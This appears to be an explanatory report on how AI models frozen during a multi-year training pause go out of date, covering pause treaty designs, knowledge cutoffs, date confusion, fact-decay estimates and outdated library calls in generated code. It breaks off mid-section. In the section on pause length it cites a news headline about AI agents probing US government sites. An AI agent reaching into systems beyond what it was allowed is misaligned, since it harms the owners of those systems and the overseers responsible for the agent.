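# Keeping AI Models Up to Date During a Multi-Year Training Pause

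## What a training pause stops and what keeps running

A training pause is a halt to training AI models beyond some set limit, whether by international agreement, by law or by a company's own decision. Most proposals for one leave existing models in service. People could keep using the chatbots and coding assistants they already had, and companies could keep charging for them. But developers would change these models little or not at all, while laws, software, prices and office-holders kept changing. This hardly matters over a few weeks, but over several years it could become one of the main drawbacks of a pause.

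### Stored and supplied knowledge

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities are stored in its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer feeds a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text better. Post-training includes later stages such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Answering a user's question, which engineers call inference, uses the weights without changing them.

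A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains nothing, and developers usually state it. The model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it can answer questions about events well, is often earlier. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests for the dates at which a model's knowledge breaks off and compares them with the dates given by the developer and by the model itself. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic gave August 2023, the model answered 2021, and the test found breaks in April and August 2023. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, the developer gave no date, the model answered September 2023, and the test pointed to July 2024. A model's own account of its cutoff is therefore poor evidence, and a frozen model will not work out unaided how many years have passed since then.

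If a model's training text ends in June 2026 and a country's finance minister resigns in 2027, the model may get the minister's name wrong when a user asks for it in 2028. With nothing else in the input, the model can draw only on stored knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights. It will most likely name the person who held the post in mid-2026, as confidently as if the answer were right. If the user pastes the government's current list of ministers above the question, the model can take the new name from the list. Information given in the input like this is supplied knowledge. Retrieval automates the pasting by using a search system to find relevant documents when the question arrives and place them in the input. Supplying the list doesn't change the weights, so if the user asks again without it, the model gives the old name.

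Knowledge that a model gets from documents is only as current as the documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models by giving them a single outdated document on questions they had answered correctly from memory. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly with no document, but an outdated one overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. A frozen model with a search tool therefore still needs somebody to keep its documents up to date.

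*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how clinical AI systems degrade, defines knowledge staleness as a gradual mismatch between what a model has learned and current guidelines, practice and discoveries. The review's usual remedies are periodic retraining, retrieval and links to live databases. A pause would leave retrieval and databases alone but complicate retraining.

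### Running, refreshing and replacing a model

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra.

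A refresh run falls between the work a pause stops and the work that keeps running. It trains an existing model further to add knowledge newer than its cutoff. It can be almost any size, from a brief fine-tuning on one year's tax rules to a long resumption of pre-training on everything published since the cutoff (continued pre-training). The chips do the same kind of work as when training a frontier model, processing text and updating the weights. To tell a refresh run from a frontier run, an inspector has to look at how much computing the run uses, which model it starts from, or what is in the data.

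The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), uses the first two of these tests. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, so even a small refresh run counts as training. It also classes all training on a model that predates the agreement as post-training. If a company resumed what engineers call pre-training on a 2026 model in 2029, the treaty would treat it as post-training and apply the lower ceiling for post-training. Placing documents in a model's input doesn't count as training under the treaty because it changes no parameters.

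Within one agreement, governments can let people run old models, limit refresh runs and ban the pre-training of new frontier models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities that authorities may need. How much refresh training the limit allows depends on the design of the pause.

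### A cap on computing power

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Under their November 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above a fixed amount of computing, with a limit ten times lower for further training of older models. Owners would have to keep all but small clusters of AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors would check what the chips are doing. The coalition would also stop research that would make training much more efficient, because a cap on computing alone slows progress without halting it. Finke (2026) likewise argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms keep improving models under a fixed cap.

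Scher and colleagues would let data centres keep running old models, and they give the existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. One reason is that continued access to AI chips gives countries a motive to join. Another is that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, though inspectors could stop people from modifying them heavily. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the proposed training limit by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Barnett, also at MIRI, makes a political argument that as society comes to depend on AI, restraint is less of a sacrifice if people can keep the systems they have, which assumes that those systems stay worth having.

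Enforcement may restrict refresh runs more than the legal text does. Training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could have chips connected by slow cables that allow inference but not training. Those chips would also be unsuitable for a large refresh run, which would need a separate, monitored site. The forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that one way to enforce a temporary pause is to require companies to spend all of their computing on inference for outside customers. Taken literally, this rules out even the smallest refresh run, although the group regards the measure as a stopgap until rules exist that allow training to resume.

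*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, raises the choice between holding each company at its present level and letting the laggards catch up with the leader. Under the looser catch-up rule, companies behind the frontier would keep pre-training new models on recent text for some time, and users could move to those instead of waiting for updates to an old one.

### A ban by subject

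A pause could also restrict training according to its purpose. Advocates of this design think only a narrow slice of AI is deeply dangerous, namely systems that do AI research, design chips or otherwise help to build their own successors (recursive self-improvement). Training for mathematics, biology, materials science or ordinary business software could continue. Advocates expect a model that specialises in biology to improve a great deal at biology and very little at AI research, because they think skills transfer poorly between domains. They also expect less resistance from companies, which could stay in business, and some of the money now going into self-improvement might go to medicine.

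This design leaves much more room for updating models. A developer could train a model on three years of new case law or clinical trials with no limit on size, as long as the data was permitted. Software would be harder to handle, because a run meant to teach a model the current versions of popular programming libraries would also include the machine-learning libraries used to train neural networks.

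Advocates of a ban by subject admit that it is much harder to enforce than a cap. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips, but a ban by subject requires continuous monitoring of which datasets and training environments go into each large run. Companies could also dispute what the ban covers, for example by claiming that exercises in machine-learning research help a biology model. A cap is cruder, but two governments that distrust each other can check it, so it looks like the more likely form for any pause that lasts years.

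### When existing models are safe to keep running

Barnett would allow inference on existing systems because he judges that they are not "catastrophically dangerous". He counts a system as dangerous in this sense if it can directly cause catastrophic harm, if it can substantially help to develop a system that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. The clause on modification matters for keeping models up to date because a refresh run is a modification. A model might be acceptable to run as it stands and still raise the question of what further training could turn it into. The earlier *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) made a narrower claim, that some AI systems will pose minimal risk and could run during a global moratorium.

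Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the same time that current models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement, but that they may soon be able to. The faster pace makes it harder than it was in 2025 to defend letting every model already in service keep running, though it does not settle whether any particular model fails Barnett's test.

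Barnett sees no good solution if a model already in service fails. Deleting it would not be enough, because training leaves many copies on many chips, the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and no state can prove to another that the last copy is gone. Authorities would have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden uses such as weapons work or AI research, or by verifying that chips run only approved models. This monitoring would have to cover even small clusters, since a few chips are enough to run a model. If the weights were already public, he thinks control could become effectively impossible. Withdrawing the newest model would also send users back to one with an earlier cutoff, so their model would be more out of date when the pause began.

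Even a model that passes carries some risk for as long as it runs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of pacing, calculates that a pause of δ months adds δ × w to total exposure, where w is the monthly hazard of the model in service. This assumes that computing power stays flat and researchers learn nothing from the pause. In a worked scenario with growing computing power, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 of exposure during the wait and saves 0.201 afterwards, because the model kept in service is still relatively low-risk. A pause that starts at month 12.8 adds as much exposure as it saves, and any later start raises total risk. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, including that risk from each advance rises in direct proportion to speed.

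### How long a pause might last

Actual and proposed pauses range from weeks to decades. In 2026, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused training of its latest models without setting an end date, according to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The open letter of March 2023 asked for at least six months. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years and that a country could leave with four months' notice. Arms treaties have often run longer; the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Scher and colleagues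 think that a halt might have to last for decades, and that five years could reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

Horizons of one, three, five and ten years cover most of this range. One year is longer than the companies' announced delays, five is Finke's term, ten is the length of the hardwired pause, and three falls between. Each horizon understates the age of what a model has learned, because models are already out of date when they are released. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024 with a stated cutoff seven months earlier. Five years into a pause, the newest text a model like that was trained on would be more than five and a half years old.

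Very few people have written directly about how this ageing would affect a pause. The literature on pausing deals mostly with verification, enforcement and the conditions for ending a pause, while the literature on ageing models generally assumes that a newer model is coming. The closest link between the two is a remark by members of the hardwired-pause group in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that some inference-only chips could have the architecture and weights of one approved model built into the circuit. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want them while frontier models are replaced so quickly. A pause would make them more attractive, but they would also make the ageing permanent, because weights built into a chip can't be refreshed. Anyone who installed such hardware in the first year would still be using the same stored knowledge in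 the tenth, and would have to supply anything newer through the input.

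## How a frozen model's knowledge of facts goes out of date

Suppose somebody in 2029 asks a model with a 2026 cutoff for help with a tax return. The model may give the 2026 income threshold, which parliament has since raised. It will leave out a levy created in 2028, and it may treat a 2027 filing deadline as still ahead. The three mistakes have different causes: a stored fact has become false, an event is missing from the weights, and the model assumes the wrong current date.

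When a threshold has changed since training, the model's old figure reads just like a correct one. If the user asks by name about a levy introduced since training, the model may decline to answer, which at least warns the user, or it may make something up. If the model is wrong about the current date, its answer can be wrong even when every fact in it is right. Researchers have mostly measured how models handle events missing from their training data, because newspapers provide thousands of dated questions. There is much less evidence on stored facts that have become false, although users are least likely to notice those.

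### Where a model's knowledge really ends

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find a model's separate effective cutoff for each source of text. For Wikipedia, they collected a version for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles, and measured various models' perplexity on each version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

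The gaps were sometimes very large. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023, which had come from general web crawls. A crawl made in 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated for years, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ by a few characters and even some that are identical, so many old versions stayed in the data.

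Models trained on an earlier dataset, the Pile, had no such gap. They matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, the date of the copy in the dataset, because the Pile's builders had included that copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on the same data without the repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier. A developer can therefore influence the effective cutoff by choosing how often the newest text appears in the training data.

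Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains that the researchers could be confident about the cause because Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its Olmo models. This let them check which versions of a document the models were trained on. They also ran the test on closed models but could not verify those results. Ai2 warns that people in fields such as medicine often rely on the stated cutoff as a safeguard, even though the model may be repeating older facts as if they were current.

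A model also knows less about events shortly before its cutoff, because writing about an event takes years to accumulate. An election produces news reports in its first week, then analyses, encyclopedia entries, court rulings and books. A developer who collects text two months after the election gets only the news reports. The result appears in the training data a few times, while the result of an election five years earlier appears thousands of times.

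*LLMLagBench*, the test from the previous section, uses questions instead of perplexity, so it also works on closed models. It has 1,713 questions about hard-to-predict news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for dates at which the average score drops abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Its refusal rate over the same periods rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%. The model's knowledge therefore stopped close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but it had started to thin almost two years earlier.

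The pattern was different for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose only break came in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that OpenAI gave. After the break, the model refused only 32% of the questions, so it kept answering most questions about events it knew little or nothing about.

Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot all have a break in the second half of February 2023. A shared cause seems likely, such as thinner coverage of 2023 in the web text they all use, or harder benchmark questions from that point on. *LLMLagBench* suggests that multiple breaks may come from separate stages of training, but it would be odd for so many developers to have ended a stage in the same fortnight.

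The table gives the dates for six models. Two columns show the number of months between the end of a model's knowledge and its release, one measured from the developer's stated cutoff and the other from the last break the test detected.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Breaks detected | Months, stated cutoff to release | Months, last break to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | November 2024 | December 2024 | 3 | 2 |
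| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 12 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2023 | 13 | 23 |

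If the same lags hold in late 2026, a model released in September 2026 has a stated cutoff between August 2025 and June 2026. People then keep using it for months. A model with a ten-month lag at release has knowledge 22 months old a year later, so people already use models whose knowledge is one to two years out of date.

### The wrong date

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested in two ways which year a model takes it to be. One was simply to ask for the current year. The other was to give the model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and see whether it continued with a past-tense verb ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The year at which the present and future forms overtake the past is the year the model implicitly treats as now.

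For 13 models that had only been pre-trained, this implied year was off from the true end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years on the same models. After post-training, the year a model gave when asked was also within a year of its data cutoff.

The usual fix, stating the date in the model's instructions, only partly works. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned an Olmo model with about a billion parameters to take account of a stated date, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. When asked the year, it gave the stated one 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. In the same test on models of up to 27 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, the best model matched its tenses to the stated year 53.3% of the time, and no other reached 40%.

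A frozen model told in its instructions that the year is 2031 might repeat the date correctly and still write about a 2028 election as though it had yet to happen. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not measure how often this causes mistakes in ordinary conversation, and all their models were small by 2026 standards. They attribute the mismatch to the two behaviors being learned at different stages. During pre-training, the model learns which verb tenses go with which years from the way people write about the past and the future, and it recalls this link much as it recalls a fact. It learns to name a current year later, from the examples used in post-training.

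To test further training, the researchers shifted every year in a set of post-training examples by a fixed amount and trained the small model on the result. Across eight target years from 1988 to 2223, the implied year matched the target exactly only once, and the paper counts this as a failure. But the exact match was for 2029, and the model aimed at 2041 was off by one year. The large errors were for years in the past or decades ahead. During a pause, the date would only have to move forward a few years, so a small refresh run might be enough to correct it, if the result carries over to larger models.

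### Tests with dated questions

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured how much worse language models predict text written after their training data ends. It compared two models of identical design, each with 287 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of text. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's ran through 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted the same articles from 2018 and 2019, which were in neither model's training data. The older model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 6.3% higher on one collection of news, 7.9% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a much larger news collection. The gap grew with each passing month.

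Predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened fastest, and predictions worsened faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. In the larger news collection, about 27% of the distinct words in any month had never occurred in the training text. The older model predicted words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", very poorly, with a perplexity of 695 at their first appearance in an article. Perplexity fell to 76 at the second appearance if the first was still in the model's input, because the model could copy the word. Larger models went out of date in the same way, and a model trained on newer text could outperform one 60% larger trained only on older text.

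Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built a test called Daily Oracle that counts wrong answers, which perplexity does not measure directly. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they picked six articles from five American news outlets and had OpenAI models turn them into questions, 31,510 in all. About half are true-or-false and the rest have four options. All are phrased as forecasts, such as which player will go on a baseball team's injured list before a certain game.

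Across all the models, accuracy fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end on true-or-false questions, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. Dai and colleagues give the relative drops, 21.55% and 11.33%, which correspond to about 14 and 7 percentage points. GPT-4, whose knowledge cutoff was April 2023, answered about 71% of the multiple-choice questions correctly for 2020 and 2021, 67% for 2022, 56% for 2023 and 52% for 2024.

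The curve measures how well a model recalls events before its cutoff and how well it predicts later ones from earlier information. Even a very well-informed person would get many of the prediction questions wrong, so the drop at the cutoff is large, but the decline afterwards can be gentle. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of September 2021, scored 59% on the true-or-false questions for 2022 and 56% on those for 2024, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

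Dai and colleagues also gave models the five most relevant news articles from an archive, none dated later than the day before the event. Newer articles helped a good deal, although Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. Accuracy still fell over the years. Finally, they gave models the article each question came from, so the task tested reading comprehension instead of forecasting. Accuracy came close to 90%, but most models still did a little worse on recent articles than on older ones.

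Dai and colleagues take this to mean that outdated weights make a model worse even at using a current document, and that further pre-training is the remedy. If so, no search tool could fully make up for a long pause. The evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop at the cutoff. They switched to different question-writing models in October 2024, and unlike Lazaridou and colleagues, they did not compare the outdated models with an up-to-date one on the same questions. They therefore can't rule out that the later questions were harder to answer from the article.

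*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests models on past events instead of future ones. Its 23,446 questions cover notable events from 2015 to April 2025, in 22 countries and the world at large, and are drawn from the sources that Wikipedia cites in its yearly summaries. Nine models answered about equally well for events from 2015 to 2022, so a frozen model does not lose the history it already holds just because time passes. For events from 2023 to 2025, accuracy fell and most of the models refused to answer more often.

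The best evidence in this study comes from two OpenAI models with stated cutoffs nine months apart, GPT-4o (October 2023) and GPT-4.1 (July 2024). GPT-4.1 led by 14 percentage points across all the questions but by only 2 on events before 2023, so nearly all of its advantage came from newer text. About 41% of the questions concern 2023 or later, which implies a lead of around 30 points on those, assuming that both published leads are plain averages over the same mix of questions.

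Almeida and colleagues also found that models scored up to 41 points lower on questions about some countries, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, than on questions about the United States. The average score for a country tended to rise with the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.73). People in poorly covered countries would therefore start a pause with models that know less about their countries, even before that knowledge goes out of date.

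### Questions on which accuracy holds up

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published from May 2023 to June 2025 and had a language model write questions from the theorems in them. Each question had a single definite answer and needed more than five steps of reasoning. After checks, 1,643 questions remained. Eight models with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025 answered them. On average, the models scored 2.19 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78 points).

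The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing key terms from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers. Accuracy on these fell after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On papers from an earlier study, three other models' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 7.6 points on multiple-choice questions about current events taken word for word from Wikipedia. When a language model reworded these questions without changing the answers, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank to 5.0 points, and GPT-4's 1.0-point drop became a 2.8-point gain.

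Researchers often treat a fall in accuracy after the cutoff as a sign that earlier test questions had leaked into a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues studied how reliable that sign is. They used an Olmo model, because its training data is public, and traced which training documents had most influenced its answers. The paper a question was based on ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of questions written by a language model, although the model had trained on every one of those papers.

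Filling in a missing term from an abstract is much easier for a model that has read the abstract, but deriving a bound takes mathematics that was just as true before the paper came out. A frozen model's ability to reason about a fully stated problem should therefore last for years, while its recall of who did what goes out of date immediately. A single curve for "accuracy after the cutoff" averages the two, weighted by the test's mix of questions.

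The models did not get better at mathematics after their training ended, so the 2.19-point rise must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which make for easier questions. If a test's difficulty can drift by two points in 26 months, a fall of one or two points over the same period could also be drift. Drift is a much less plausible explanation for larger differences, such as Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 0.93 to 0.05 or the 14-point gap between the two OpenAI models.

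Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, found that in plain text prediction, too, the decline depends on the material. Their models got worse over time at predicting BBC news but stayed level on new Wikipedia text. They had a language model sort about 500 passages from each source, and it classified 98% of the Wikipedia passages as being about the past and 92% of the BBC passages as being about recent events. They also asked models to forecast events, and found that newer versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT started out more accurate than their predecessors but declined faster. A more accurate model can lose more accuracy before it reaches the level of guessing, so the best models at the start of a pause may lose the most.

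### A simple formula

A formula makes it possible to see how these pieces combine over several years. Let A₀ be the model's accuracy at its effective cutoff, f the share of questions about facts that can change, and r the yearly rate at which such facts change. If every changeable fact is equally likely to change at any moment, the share still unchanged after t years is e^(−rt). Accuracy on questions about things that existed at the cutoff is then

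A(t) = A₀ × [(1 − f) + f × e^(−rt)]

The formula counts the model's answer as wrong whenever the correct answer has changed. Accuracy never falls below A₀(1 − f), because a fraction 1 − f of the questions have permanent answers, such as the year a war ended.

None of these studies measures f or r. Daily Oracle has new questions every day, and TiEBe asks about past events whose answers don't change, so both measure only missing events. Measuring r would require asking a frozen model the same questions every year and correcting the answer key each time. Everyday facts can give a rough value. If ministers stay in office for five years on average, r for their names is 1/5, or 0.2 a year.

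To account for new events, let n be the share of questions about things that didn't exist at the cutoff, and suppose the model gets all of these wrong. Overall accuracy is then (1 − n) × A(t). The table assumes that n = 1 − e^(−0.05t), which gives 5% of questions after one year, 14% after three, 22% after five and 39% after ten. All the figures are illustrative. They assume a starting accuracy of 90%, particular values of f and r, and a model with no search tool or documents.

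| Years since effective cutoff | Slow-changing subject (f = 0.1, r = 0.1) | Mixed use (f = 0.3, r = 0.2) | Fast-changing subject (f = 0.6, r = 0.4) | Mixed use, with new events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 72% | 81% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 52% | 67% |
| 5 | 86% | 73% | 43% | 57% |
| 10 | 84% | 67% | 37% | 40% |

In the mixed case, outdated facts and new events each cause a loss of four or five points in the first year. The yearly loss from outdated facts then shrinks because most of the changeable facts have already changed, and the second five years add only six points. New events keep accumulating, and by the tenth year they account for more than half of the total loss. The slow-changing column could represent a history tutor and the fast-changing column an assistant that answers questions about prices and office-holders, so how long a frozen model stays useful on its own depends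 heavily on who is using it.

Using a single value of r overstates the long-run loss of old facts. Suppose half the changeable facts change at a rate of 0.5 a year and half at 0.1. If all of them changed at the average rate of 0.3, 5% would be unchanged after ten years. Calculating the two groups separately gives 19%. The facts that change quickly go out of date early, leaving mostly durable ones, so a real decay curve should fall fastest at first and then flatten more than the formula suggests.

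The years in the table count from the effective cutoff, not from the start of a pause. If the cutoff came a year before the pause, accuracy under the mixed assumptions five years into the pause would be 71% without new events and 53% with them, rather than the 73% and 57% in the five-year row.

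## Changing software libraries and interfaces

A model with outdated knowledge of software may write code that doesn't run, or that runs but returns different results from the ones the programmer expects. But programming is also the field where a frozen model can most easily make up for what it doesn't know, because the documentation is usually online and a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) can test its code.

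### From release note to broken code

A library is a collection of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. The functions' names and the inputs they accept, called parameters, make up the library's application programming interface, or API. Maintainers publish a library in numbered versions, usually following a convention called semantic versioning, in which a version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. They raise the first part (a major release) for changes that may break existing code, and the second or third for changes that should not. Careful maintainers deprecate a function before removing it, which means that it still works but they advise against using it and usually name a replacement.

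PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, has twice replaced its least-squares function, which finds the best fit to a set of equations. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) dates the first change to August 2019, when version 1.2 deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and the second to June 2021, when version 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Version 1.9 also included a notice that a future release would remove `torch.lstsq`.

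Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2021. That text contains many programs that call `torch.lstsq` and few or none that call its replacement, so when a user asks for a least-squares fit, the model writes `torch.lstsq`. The program still works in PyTorch 1.9. In a release without the function, it stops with an error at that line, so the user can at least see where the problem is.

A change in behaviour can be harder to notice. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, describes one in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Version 0.22 changed the default value of one setting in a tool that sorts data into categories. The same few lines of code had an accuracy of 0.05 under version 0.21 and 0.82 under version 0.22, with no error message in either case. The new default was better in this case, but a model that remembers only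 the old one would misjudge what the program does.

### How fast the backlog grows

Breaking changes, which can make existing code fail, often appear in releases that are not supposed to contain them. *Breaking Bad?* (2021) found them in 20.1% of non-major upgrades in Maven Central, the main collection of Java packages. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found them in 28.6% of such upgrades for the Go language. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (2026) studied 49 packages and found that major releases rearranged the top level of a package about 5.2 times as often as other releases. Nineteen of the 49 had not yet reached version 1, so their maintainers had made no promise of stability.

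These studies count releases, but a user of a frozen model also needs to know how much of a library has changed. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked every public function in the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across nine or ten versions of each. Maintainers had added, changed or dropped between 33% and 71% of the functions, depending on the library.

The table gives a rough estimate of the backlog at these rates. The Java and Go estimates assume that a library has four non-major releases a year, each equally likely to contain a breaking change. The Python estimates assume that the tracked versions span five years and that functions change at a steady rate.

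| Years since cutoff | Java library has had a breaking release | Go library has had a breaking release | Python functions added, changed or dropped (slowest library) | Python functions added, changed or dropped (fastest library) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 74% | 8% | 22% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 21% | 52% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99% | 33% | 71% |

Most of these changes don't affect any particular program. In the Go study, client programs used 3.1% of the changed items, although about a third of the programs may have been affected. Chen and colleagues report that library updates in Java projects fail 4.35% of the time when moving to the next version and 11.58% of the time when jumping straight to the latest. But programs use many libraries. If a program uses 20 and the failures are independent, at least one update fails 59% of the time when each library moves to its next version and 91% of the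 time when each jumps to its latest. Code from a model several years past its training cutoff has to jump to the latest versions.

Programmers are often slow to update their libraries, so a frozen model can stay useful for a while. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that projects skip 69% of the releases of the libraries they use. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files listing the library versions that projects need, and found many projects well behind the latest release. A model two years out of date may therefore match the code that many people are running. This stops helping in a longer pause, because maintainers eventually stop fixing security holes in old versions and projects have to upgrade.

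Libraries will probably keep changing during a pause. Chen and colleagues cite a study of JavaScript packages in which 939 of 1,519 breaking changes (61.8%) were made to improve the design of an interface, and most of the rest removed redundant code or improved names. Maintainers would make these changes whether or not anyone was training new models.

### Old functions in generated code

Models were writing outdated code well before anyone proposed a multi-year training pause. Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, then found 28,125 real functions on the web that used one or the other. They cut each function off just before the relevant line and had seven models complete it, ranging from CodeGen, with 350 million parameters, to GPT-3.5. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result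 as a deprecated-usage rate of 25% to 38%.

Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The training data contains a great deal of code that uses the deprecated functions, and the model has no information, when it writes code, that a function is deprecated. Both causes can apply even when a function changed before the model's cutoff. If a model was trained last month on ten years of public code, its training data still contains more uses of the old function than of the new one. Wang and colleagues also tried an automatic repair, in which software replaces the deprecated name and has the model rewrite the rest of the line. This corrected more than 85% of the deprecated calls for every open model they tested.

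Cipollone and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern in much newer models. They asked 13 models to choose the right function for a piece of code, name a function from its description, and recall a function's parameters. The models had no tools and could not reason at length before answering. The table compares functions that stayed the same in every tracked version with functions that maintainers added, changed or dropped.

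| Model | Score on unchanged functions | Score on changing functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap was widest for the most recent versions. A likelier cause than distance from the model's cutoff, which did not explain the gap, is that programmers have published less code for newer versions. Text about news events is similarly sparse for the months before a cutoff. Bigger models in the Qwen3.5 family scored higher overall, but their scores fell just as steeply for newer versions. When the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with three models that could reason before answering, scores rose but the gap widened at the same rate.

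Stating the library's version in the prompt had no measurable effect on accuracy, while describing the function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The models had evidently learned many of the functions but not which versions they belonged to. Most of their wrong answers used another real function that existed in the requested version. Such code often runs, so no error prompts anyone to check the documentation.

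### What documentation repairs

Ashik and colleagues tested how well models can use information about changes made after their training. They collected 270 changes from eight popular Python libraries, all in versions released after December 2023. Of these, 45 were deprecations or removals, 128 were changes to existing functions and 97 were new functions. Eleven models with earlier cutoffs each wrote a short program for every change, for a total of 2,970 programs in each condition.

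In the first condition, the model received only a short description of the change, such as a note that SciPy had removed its `histogram` function and that users should call NumPy's instead. In the next, it also received the full documentation. In the last, the researchers told the model to reason step by step, then check its program against the documentation and correct it.

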